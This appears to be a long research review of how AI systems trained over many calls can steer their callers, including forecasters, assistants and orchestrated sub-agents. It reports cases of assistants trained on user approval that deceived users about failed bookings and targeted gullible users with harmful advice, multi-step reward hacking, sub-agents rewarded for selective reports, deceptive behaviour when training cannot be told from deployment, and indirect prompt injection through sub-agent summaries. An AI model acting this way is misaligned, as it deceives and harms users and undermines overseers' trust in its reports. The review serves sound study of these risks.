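A similar difficulty would arise with a planner for a single company. Its developer could rotate several planners among several companies during training, so that making a company's next question easier would help a competing planner. But each planner would have less information about the company it was advising, and the companies' needs might differ too much for a fair comparison of the planners.

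Even where swapping works, outputs still affect later inputs. Swapping removes the learner's incentive to cause a change without adding an incentive to prevent one. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this, because readers may change their minds after seeing good arguments or evidence, and a recommender with an incentive to keep their opinions fixed would interfere with that.

### Experimental evidence for influence across calls

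The two tests show three ways in which training can make later calls matter, and work on larger systems supports some of them.

**A reward can span several calls.** In a simple case, cooperation appeared when the REINFORCE outer loop summed rewards over several rounds. For more capable systems, *MONA* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce *multi-step reward hacks*, plans that earn high reward over several steps in ways the designers don't want. To prevent these, it proposes optimizing each step separately while an overseer judges the longer-term effects. There is strong evidence that rewards spanning several calls can produce planning over many steps, but whether a plan uses the caller's reaction depends on the task.

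**An outer loop can keep the versions that do well over many calls.** Population-based training does this automatically. A company does something similar by hand if it tries several assistants for a month and keeps the one customers return to most. But it would compare only a few versions, so the effect might be too weak to matter. Krueger and colleagues' results cover automatic selection with many learners and many rounds, and applying them to a company's product decisions is conjecture.

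Selection over many calls doesn't necessarily produce a system that plans over many calls. For example, a policy that consists of one number can't plan. A system that predicts consequences could adapt to new situations, which would give it an advantage over one that repeats whatever worked before. But if its predictions were poor, it would often choose actions it had overrated, and simple habits might do better.

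**Calls can share parameters or memory.** The Q-learning runs are the clearest example, because the averages carried information from one round to the next even though the learner gave future rewards no weight. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar effect in language-model agents that continue to learn from experience. An agent that starts by following its rules can drift toward self-interested behavior as it repeatedly breaks them and is well rewarded. In a group, successful violations can spread as agents imitate one another.

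This kind of drift could make an assistant's hundredth answer very different from its first, even if the assistant didn't choose the early answers for their effect on the later ones. For a planner with memory, developers would need to test whether it still gives the same early answers when they erase its memory before the later calls.

### Reasons that remain conjecture

A planner might also consider outcomes beyond the current call because of the goals it has learned or the way it reasons, though the evidence for this is weaker.

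A model rewarded only for the present call could still learn a goal that extends beyond that call. One argument is that such a goal may be simpler, since "make accurate forecasts" needs no time limit, unlike "make accurate forecasts until this call ends." If training favors simple goals, it could favor the first. Another argument is that a model with a long-term goal would have a reason to score well in training, because a low score would lead training to change the goal. The goal could then persist even though the developer never rewarded it.

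The closest experimental evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in 2025 that language models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this outside Anthropic. The result makes it more plausible that training on one task can shape behavior in others, but a model can carry over a bad habit without acting in one task to affect the next.

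*Imitation of far-sighted agents* is easier to picture. People make plans that last for years, and a language model learns from what they write. A caller who asks a model to answer as a particular entrepreneur might get a reply that lays the groundwork for a later negotiation, because that is what the entrepreneur would do. Language models can certainly write long-term plans this way, but it is much less clear whether the imitation would last across separate calls and lead the model to steer the caller.

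Finally, a model might *treat its choice as also deciding what other calls to the same program choose*. In the prisoner's dilemma test, such a model could reason that its past and future selves make the same choice it makes now. Its present reward is 0 if they all cooperate and −1/2 if they all defect. It would therefore cooperate to improve its present reward, even though it places no value on later rounds.

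*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a related case in which two players face a prisoner's dilemma but don't know whether their actions will be swapped. If a swap is as likely as not, each player's expected payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If a model can't tell training from ordinary use, the same kind of uncertainty might lead it to behave deceptively when it expects to gain more from deception in one setting than it loses in the other.

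Training on immediate reward discourages this reasoning, because a learner loses half a point each time it cooperates. That may keep a model from reasoning this way during training, but the unit tests can't show whether it does, since their learners are far too simple to reason about copies of themselves. Context swapping could also fail if a model did reason this way. The benefit of cooperating would go to another copy, but the model would expect the same benefit from the copy before it.

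### Whether language models are myopic

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of existing text. This looks like one-step training because the model gets a separate score for each token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that whether the model is myopic depends on which of three things the word means: ignoring the future, caring only about the next prediction, or ignoring the effects of one's own predictions.

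Language models take the future into account. When a model predicts the next move in a record of a chess game, it is scored on that move alone, but working out the opponent's possible replies and looking several moves ahead helps it predict the move.

Training also adjusts the model's computation at each position in a text to improve its predictions at later positions. The model can use the internal values it computes at one position when it processes later ones, so training traces later errors back through those connections to the earlier computation. A model with limited capacity may therefore predict one token slightly less well to prepare for harder ones. The essay gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

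The essay also describes informal experiments in which its author and colleagues blocked these backward adjustments. They trained four ordinary models and four modified ones, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The modification made little difference to the smallest models but reduced the performance of larger ones more. The essay gives no exact results and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

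A comment on the essay explains why preparing for later tokens differs from steering them. In its example, a model reads the number 10 and must predict the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two.) One part of the model interprets the input for both predictions, and two other parts make one prediction each. The part that predicts 89 is too weak to calculate it from scratch.

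The part that predicts 55 could help the weaker part by answering 55.0000000000034, which encodes the 9th number, 34, in the decimals. The weaker part could then add 55 and 34. But training discourages this because it scores the first prediction only on its own accuracy, and the extra decimals make that score worse. Training also gives the weaker part the true answer, 55, so it never receives the encoded 34.

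Training adjusts the shared part for both predictions, however, so it can learn to prepare information that helps with 89, even if this makes the prediction of 55 somewhat worse. Training still doesn't reward it for changing the first answer to make the second question easier.

In ordinary training on existing text, as with Finnveden's fixed set of past questions, the model's answers can't affect the data. The model may learn to predict people who seek influence, but training doesn't reward it for influencing its later inputs.

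This separation becomes weaker when a model's training text includes writing by earlier models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that when language models train on generated text, the quality and diversity of later text fall by amounts that depend on the original human writing. Losses were larger when that writing had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when it was more varied in meaning or higher in quality. Political lean could strengthen, weaken or reverse. These experiments show that models' outputs can change later training data, but not that a model chooses its outputs to cause that change.

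Developers usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning, which can directly reward a model for influencing later steps. In a simple version, they score a whole conversation at the end, and training makes every token in a high-scoring conversation more likely, so the opening reply gets credit for what went well afterward. If a vague first answer leads the user to ask an easier question, training may reward the vagueness, as in the first section's two-call example.

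Even if the developer scores each reply separately, the model can learn to write early tokens that help with later ones, such as the steps of a calculation before the answer. Developers usually want this. But if several agents share a reward, each can also have an incentive to influence calls that the others make.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a 2023 proposal by one of the original paper's authors, suggests trying the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The difficulty is specifying the model's goal. A tester could describe the game in a prompt, but the answer might depend heavily on the wording. The author prefers to train the model further on the game, with rewards for the current round only. If the model still cooperated, the author would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous and recommend not deploying it until someone had investigated.

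However, a cooperative model might only be imitating the many people who have written about cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas. It might also recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and hide what it would otherwise do. One commenter saw no way at the time to distinguish a model's own behavior from imitation. Another suggested writing the test in an invented language, different enough from the training text that the model couldn't copy a familiar response.

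## People who consult forecasts and assistants

Krueger and colleagues simulated the news readers in their experiment and used a formula to determine how they changed. Real people have beliefs about what a machine can predict, and these beliefs can affect their choices even when the machine predicts nothing.

### Choosing under a supposed prediction

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. They used Newcomb's problem (Nozick, 1969), in which a participant sees two boxes. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction, and their choice can't change what is in the box.

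| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only Box B** | $3 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect Box B to contain $3 only if they leave Box A behind.

In the first study, half of the 200 participants learned that an AI had predicted their choice, and the other half learned that a random wheel had determined the contents of Box B. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group. In the second study, with 601 participants, 45% took only Box B when the instructions merely mentioned an AI, 42% after chatting with one, and 15.3% with a random device.

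Across both studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it, so multiplying them by 3.39 would raise a share of 15.3% to about 38%. They also estimate that the prediction reduced earnings by 10.7% if Box B is always full and by 42.9% if it is always empty. These earnings estimates assume that everyone would otherwise take both boxes, which overstates the AI's effect because some people in the random groups also gave up the dollar.

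It is less clear why people did this. Suppose a participant treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability *p*. Taking only Box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so taking only Box B is better if *p* is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, although nobody had told them anything about it. At 62%, taking both boxes is better, because it is worth $2.14 and taking only Box B is worth $1.86.

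Individual estimates varied, but people who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they expected their final choice to match the one they anticipated making. They inferred this from a statistical model rather than measuring it in each person. Some participants said they took only Box B to outwit an AI that would expect them to play it safe and take both. If the AI had expected that, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing. Part of the effect may therefore come from people who misunderstood the game, even though everyone had to pass a comprehension check.

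The effect also occurs with predictions from human experts. In the third study, 303 people read stories with the same structure as the game. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, based on a prediction of whether the reader will interview elsewhere, and the reader must decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the sure benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when human experts had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. These choices were hypothetical.

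### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. Overall, the predictions matched people's choices 50.7% of the time at first and 59.2% by the end, although the AI never changed its predictions.

Nearly all of the increase came from the group for whom the AI predicted "both boxes". Box B was always empty for these people, so anyone who took only Box B earned nothing. By the last round only 30.6% still did so, which made the prediction right for about 69% of the group. In the other group it was right for about 49%. The prediction became more accurate because it determined the payoffs and people learned from them, which they could do without any faith in AI.

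Naito and Shirado point out that the 30.6% is still twice the share in the second study's random groups. But the people in those groups played only once, and the fourth study had no random group of its own, so it can't separate the effect of believing in the AI from the effect of playing repeatedly.

In the first three studies, nobody saw the prediction before choosing, so its content could not have influenced anyone's choice. The fourth study meets the first condition for steering, that what the caller does depends on the report, because people who saw different predictions later behaved differently. It doesn't meet the other two conditions. The studies show influence, but the AI made no real predictions in any of them, and no search, training or score could have favored one prediction over another.

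The results also suggest that rewarding accurate predictions could leave people worse off. If a developer had scored the two fixed predictions by their accuracy in the last round, "both boxes" would have scored higher, 69% to 49%, but that prediction would also have cost each participant the $3 in Box B.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Doctors use forecasts to decide whom to treat, and a forecast can remain accurate because it leads them to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical center gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the best forecasts.

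Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would have helped and continues to give it to those who gain nothing from it.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the treatment works as follows:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
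|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Total alive | 100 | 80 |
| Model's discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row shows a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. In this example, 20 more patients die under the new policy, but the model's score improves because patients with poor forecasts now do even worse.

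Conversely, a helpful model's score can fall because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors use a model to identify the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's score falls from 0.70 to about 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that checked only the score would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and might withdraw the useful heart model.

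Checking *calibration*, whether forecasts match the actual frequencies, would reveal that something had changed, but poor calibration after deployment can be a sign of benefit or of harm. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumors, and only 20% of those patients now survive. The heart model would also look badly calibrated, because it predicted 40 heart attacks and only 20 occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment had no effect.

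The proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patient, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of this case, some harmful models had improved scores even when treatment effects were ordinary and the two groups did not respond very differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not estimate how many hospitals use such models, but they point to small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

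They prefer to check with a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how the two groups' patients do. Comparing results before and after deployment is easier, but other changes in care over the same period could explain the difference.

The radiotherapy example meets the first condition because treatment depends on the forecast. It also meets the third if the hospital judges the model by its ranking score, which is higher when doctors withhold treatment. It doesn't meet the second because the developers trained the model on old records, before its forecasts could affect anyone. It would meet the second if a hospital tried several models and kept whichever ranked patients best in use. The hospital would then be selecting partly for models whose harm improves their scores, even if every developer had aimed only at accuracy.

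### Mistakes that produce no warning

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that someone trusts enough to use and that comes true because of how they use it. The definition includes cases where something else would have caused the outcome if the prediction hadn't. In their view, such predictions usually begin when people treat as fixed something that their own actions affect. For example, a lender may treat the risk of default as a fact about the borrower, even though a bad credit score makes loans more expensive and so makes default more likely.

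In one example, several police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. They don't know that a software fault has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas, while another only changes which officers work there. Suppose 20 offenses occur in every area each month, and ordinary patrols record 10 of them while extra patrols record 16. The first captain sees 16 recorded offenses in the predicted areas and 10 elsewhere, which seems to confirm the forecasts. The second sees 10 everywhere and realizes that something is wrong.

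The amount of crime is the same in both precincts. The first captain's patrols change only how much of it the police record, whereas the radiotherapy forecast changed how many patients lived. King and Mertens count both as self-fulfilling, and call the mistakes they conceal "errors without error signals". In the radiotherapy example, however, whether people see an error signal depends on what they check. The hospital gets no warning from the ranking score, but gets an ambiguous one from the calibration.

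When a forecast comes true, people may trust the next one more. If developers retrain the system on the new police records, the following month's forecasts can also make areas with extra patrols appear more dangerous. Training would then depend on what the captain did with earlier forecasts, as the second condition requires. The third condition would hold if developers judged the system by accuracy, since random forecasts look accurate only when the captain acts on them.

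People can understand how a prediction affects the outcome and still be unable to learn whether it was right. If doctors predict that a patient in a coma will not recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. No one can then find out whether the prediction was wrong. King and Mertens warn that doctors who see many such cases may become more confident in the test behind the prediction, even though these cases provide no evidence of its accuracy.

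It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible. The forecaster was only trying to predict the outcome, and the person using the forecast was only preparing for it, so both may think they don't have to justify causing it. Companies make this worse when they separate the analysts who build a model from the managers who act on it, because neither group sees the whole process.

Most of this is a philosophical argument supported by examples, and it does not establish how common the problem is. One example is a real experiment, published in 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make unusual intellectual progress. They had actually picked those pupils at random. Eight months later, the pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects, but because the pupils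 were chosen at random, it is unlikely that the teachers were simply given good predictions.

### Assistants trained on simulated approval

No training rewarded the forecasters above for winning people over. Developers can give an assistant such training by rewarding it when its users approve of its replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the rounds continued with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

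| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Help with a booking | Replies that didn't mention a failed booking | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | Later replies, after they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers so that more users tried it |
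| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Because it is unrealistic for every user to reward harmful advice, Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2% in the therapy setting. The model still learned to give these users harmful advice while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It identified them by cues in their background information, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It also learned to target them when that information didn't explicitly describe them as gullible.

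A small calculation shows why training favors this. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of cautious ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 70%. An assistant that is cautious with everyone gets 69.2% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. An assistant that encourages only the susceptible users gets 70.4%, which a developer who looked only at the average would see as a small improvement.

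Two attempts to prevent the behavior had limited success. Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

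All three conditions hold in these experiments. Simulated users reacted to what the assistant told them, their reactions shaped its training, and harmful replies received higher ratings. The advice setting comes closest to influence across calls, because the user acts between two replies and the result affects how they rate the second reply. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. Most of the training covered one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on up to ten were too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse.

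The experiments also don't establish whether the model predicted users' reactions and chose its replies based on those predictions. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it often planned to deceive users, and nearly always claimed that this was for their own good. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Since no real people took part, the experiments also can't show how many users would reward harmful replies or act on them.

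### Ratings from real users

Meta has since trained an assistant on real reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will respond to a reply with a "Love" emoji. Developers used its predictions as one training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests that compared versions of the assistant, Love reactions rose by 28%.

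All three conditions hold here too, if the reaction counts as the user's conduct. But people might react more warmly because the answers are better, because the assistant flatters them, or both, and we can't tell which by counting reactions. The 28% figure also doesn't measure whether the training changed what users asked next or did afterward.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The tool looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

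In some of these conversations, one reply led to the next question. For example, some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its text with few or no changes, and came straight back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. Other users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users chose to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of rated conversations with such a risk appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who left ratings and their trust in AI may have changed over that time.

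This is good evidence for the first condition, since people acted on the replies and returned with new questions that depended on them. The ratings also partly support the third, because approval was higher where the risk was greater. The study can't establish the second, because it observed conversations without changing the model's training, so it doesn't show that users' approval caused Claude to answer as it did. Many users also asked for scripts or firm judgments, and would probably have liked them from any assistant.

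Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use it to reward an assistant. Sharma and colleagues gave artificial prompts to a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply that posed the greater risk to the user's independence. Training an assistant with this model could therefore reward such replies, though the test doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

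Flattery can also have other causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier work found a tendency to agree with users in models trained only to predict text, though this result did not hold for OpenAI's models of this kind. The same paper describes a 2025 test in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If a model already tends to agree with people, flattery in the finished assistant doesn't show that training on approval caused it. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a current model, only one of them on users' ratings, and compare what their users go on to ask and do.

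## Language-model sub-agents that report to an orchestrator

In many newer systems, a language model rather than a person reads the planner's answer and comes back with another question. An *orchestrator* is a language-model agent that splits a task into parts and delegates them to *sub-agents*, each of which carries out one part and reports back. The orchestrator is the caller, and the sub-agent fills the planner's role, although it often does more than plan and may search the web, run code or edit files before it reports.

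### What each agent sees

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or give a final answer. It can't open a web page or run a command, so everything it learns about the world during the task comes from its sub-agents' reports.

For each subtask, the orchestrator writes an instruction, selects useful facts from earlier attempts, and chooses the sub-agent's tools and model. The sub-agent works for up to 50 steps, then returns a short result, any files or references, and any error messages. Another language model condenses the record of the sub-agent's steps into a few bullet points about what is finished and what remains. The orchestrator's prompt has a place for these summaries but not for the full record.

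Hermes, a set of delegation schemes that Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested mainly on mathematics problems, shares even less. A sub-agent sees only the text of its own task. It can't see other sub-agents' work, or the original problem unless the orchestrator copies it into the task. It reports what it worked on, a one- or two-sentence summary of its findings, and its answer. In one example, three sub-agents each wrote about 15,000 to 21,000 characters of reasoning, and the orchestrator received a few lines from each.

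Designers hide sub-agents' work from the orchestrator partly because language models often use long inputs poorly. Ruan and colleagues tested this for the sub-agents' own inputs, varying what the orchestrator passed to them on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The system answered 96% correctly when the orchestrator selected the relevant facts, 84% when it passed on everything and 86% when it passed on only the instruction. The gap between the best two results is five questions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The test doesn't show how much detail sub-agents should report back.

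### One finding across several decisions

Ruan and colleagues give the orchestrator's decisions in full for one GAIA question. It asks how many figures in a set of the twelve Chinese zodiac animals, from a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, have a visible hand. The system reached the right answer, 11, after nine delegated attempts:

1. The orchestrator guessed the set's catalogue numbers. The first sub-agent reported that they belonged to unrelated works, so the orchestrator told the second to avoid them and suggested others.
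2. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had noted that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves.
3. The orchestrator told the sixth sub-agent that earlier analysis "suggested" this about the snake.
4. Before the seventh attempt, the orchestrator cited a description that named the snake as the only exception. It now wrote that the snake "definitely" had no visible hands, and asked for a check of the other eleven figures.
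5. The eighth and ninth sub-agents had to check all twelve, but their instructions repeated the finding about the snake. The ninth also learned that the expected answer was 11.
6. The orchestrator answered 11.

The finding about the snake was correct. If it had been wrong, the seventh attempt could not have corrected it, because the orchestrator had left the snake out of the check. The eighth and ninth sub-agents could have caught the mistake, but they would have started with a false expectation.

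A report can change the next decision in several places:

| Part of the report | Decision it can change |
|---|---|
| Whether the work is "done" or "partial" | Whether to finish or send another sub-agent |
| Which findings the summary keeps | Which facts to pass on and which checks to skip |
| How certain the wording is | Whether to check a finding again |
| Which approaches failed | What to tell later sub-agents to avoid |

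The first of these matters most in AOrchestra's software installation tasks. Each new sub-agent starts on a fresh copy of the computer, so delegating again discards the earlier work. The orchestrator's instructions are to submit the work when a sub-agent reports that it is done and the report covers every requirement. The orchestrator can compare the report with the requirements, but it can't run the tests itself. It may therefore submit faulty work if a sub-agent wrongly reports "done", or delegate again and lose good work if the sub-agent wrongly reports "partial".

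### Team rewards and local rewards

These systems meet the first condition for steering because the orchestrator's next instruction depends on the last report. Whether they meet the other two depends on how developers train the sub-agents.

Ruan and colleagues trained only the orchestrator, on about 2,000 example runs, and left the sub-agents' model unchanged. Li and colleagues also trained only on what the orchestrator wrote. They rewarded the orchestrator when the final answer was correct and treated the sub-agents' reports as fixed input. However, Hermes uses the same model in both roles, so training the orchestrator also changes the sub-agents and could alter their later reports by accident. But training never rewards a report for what the orchestrator did after reading it.

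Other developers do train sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the rewards they use. A *team reward* gives every agent credit for the final result, while a *local reward* scores each agent on its own subtask. Many methods combine the two.

Suppose a sub-agent investigates why a login test failed. It finds that the test expects an outdated error message and that the password check has a fault no test covers. If it reports both problems, the orchestrator asks for both repairs, and the larger repair often breaks something else. If it reports only the error message, the orchestrator asks for one small change. The team's reward is 1 if all the tests pass, and a separate grader who knows about both problems scores the sub-agent's diagnosis.

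| Report | Local reward | Chance that the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 0.9 | 50% |
| Only the error message | 0.4 | 80% |

The local reward is higher for the full report, but the team reward is higher for the selective one because of what the orchestrator does next. If a developer weights the team reward by *w* and the local reward by 1 − *w*, the selective report scores higher when *w* is above 0.625.

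Training can act on this difference even if the sub-agent never predicts the orchestrator's reaction. GRPO, a common training method, runs the same task several times and reinforces what the model wrote in runs that scored above the group's average. If half the runs contain each kind of report, the average team reward is 0.65. The runs with selective reports score 0.15 above it on average, so training makes such reports more common.

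A team reward can also improve reports. If the tests covered the password fault, omitting it from the report would make them fail, and the same training would favor the full report. The problem arises in the example because the tests measure only part of what the user wants, and the sub-agent's summary can leave out information about the rest that the orchestrator needs.

Zhang classifies M-GRPO, which extends GRPO to a hierarchy of agents, as a hybrid of local and team-wide rewards. In Context-Folding, an agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and compresses the work into a summary when it returns. Zhang lists Context-Folding under both individual rewards and hybrids. In Zhang's comparison, both methods apply the team reward directly, so a summary could be rewarded for what happens after it is read. The size of that reward depends on the weights and on what the local rewards measure.

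A purely local reward removes this gain, as long as the orchestrator isn't the grader. A separate grader needs access to the work itself, because a sub-agent could make unfinished work look complete in its summary. Zhang also warns that agents with individual rewards may focus on subtasks they can easily solve, at the team's expense.

### How much credit one summary gets

In a long task, it is hard to judge any one summary by the team's reward. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.5 system can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps. If such a run fails, every report in it may receive the same blame, although most had nothing to do with the failure. Zhang notes that one critical message could turn a failing run of this length into a success and still get no more credit than routine messages.

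Researchers are trying to assign credit more precisely. A method called C3 credits a message by estimating what would have happened if the agent had sent a different one. Suppose the team succeeds 80% of the time after the actual message and 50% of the time after the substitutes. The message then gets credit for the 30-percentage-point difference. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates this counterfactual effect for single messages.

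C3 credits a message for its effect on everything that follows, including the orchestrator's decisions. Such precise credit would help developers reward the one warning that saved a project, but it would also strengthen a sub-agent's incentive to steer the orchestrator. In the login example, C3 would credit the selective report with raising the chance of success, whereas an ordinary team reward would mix that effect with those of many other messages.

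### Reports that also train the orchestrator

A sub-agent in AOrchestra can't ask for help and then continue. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROACTIVE AGENTIC ORCHESTRATION* that this lets small problems grow. Suppose a sub-agent must run for at least 40 steps to keep its work coherent, and the orchestrator can correct it only when it finishes. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, the orchestrator has at most a 12.5% chance (5/40) of correcting it within five steps of when it arises.

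Feng and colleagues' system, POrchestra, lets sub-agents pause and send the orchestrator a status, a request and supporting evidence. Sub-agents can ask for a different goal, more background, other tools or a larger budget. Feng and colleagues report that this improved task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative. The system also gives sub-agents more chances to influence the orchestrator, and some of their requests concern their own resources.

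The requests can also affect later tasks. When a sub-agent reports a problem, a copy of the orchestrator's model judges whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator caused it. If so, the copy writes advice on improving that decision, and training moves the orchestrator toward the decision it would have made with that advice. For example, if a sub-agent asks for a larger budget and the copy identifies the original budget as the cause, the orchestrator may learn to give larger budgets in future.

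The judging model sees the sub-agent's steps as well as its report, which gives some protection against unfounded requests. It should also ignore problems that the orchestrator didn't cause, such as a user changing the requirements halfway through. This training rewards only the orchestrator, so it doesn't by itself teach sub-agents to make requests that the orchestrator will grant. A developer who also gave the sub-agents a team reward would add that incentive.

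### Plain errors

Most false reports can be explained without incentives. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the orchestrator asked three sub-agents how many integers up to 100 equal *a* + *b* + *ab* for two different positive integers *a* and *b*. They answered 69, 71 and 69, all wrong. The orchestrator noticed the disagreement and sent out a second round of tasks, and all three sub-agents then gave the correct answer, 70.

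One of the first reports gave 69 as the result of subtracting 24 primes and 4 squares of primes from 98 numbers, but the correct result is 70. An orchestrator could have found this mistake without a second round by checking the subtraction. Another report miscounted the primes, and a reader could not have detected this from its few lines without recounting them.

In a second example, the three sub-agents gave three different wrong answers. One put a number in the answer field and added that it was only a placeholder because the search was unfinished. A program that passed on only the answer field would have hidden this warning.

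Li and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 238 competition problems. It solved 37.1% on its own but only 16.2% when it had to delegate to copies of itself. After training as an orchestrator, it solved 47.3% by delegating and 36.4% on its own. Its score alone had hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from setting better tasks and using the reports better. These figures combine several kinds of failure, including badly written tasks, wrong reports and poor use of correct ones, so they don't show how often an orchestrator accepts a false report.

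A report can also mislead by omission, as the shorter printer list did. Wu and Gartner (2026), in *Context Cartography*, point out that a summary may omit a distinction that the receiving agent needs. If the system has deleted the original record, nobody can recover that distinction. Keeping the record wouldn't prevent the omission, but it would let the orchestrator have the summary checked against it.

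### Text planted by outsiders

Sub-agents often read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. An outsider can put instructions in these texts, and a language model may follow them as though they came from its user. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

A chain of agents can make planted text harder to recognize. The sub-agent that reads a web page can see that the text came from the web. But if it repeats a planted instruction in its summary, the orchestrator receives the instruction from its own sub-agent and may trust it more. Zhang cites cases from TAMAS, a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, in which a poisoned summary led an orchestrator to start the wrong sub-agent or misroute a task. In other work, planted text survived in memory shared by several agents and spread to agents that had never read the original source.

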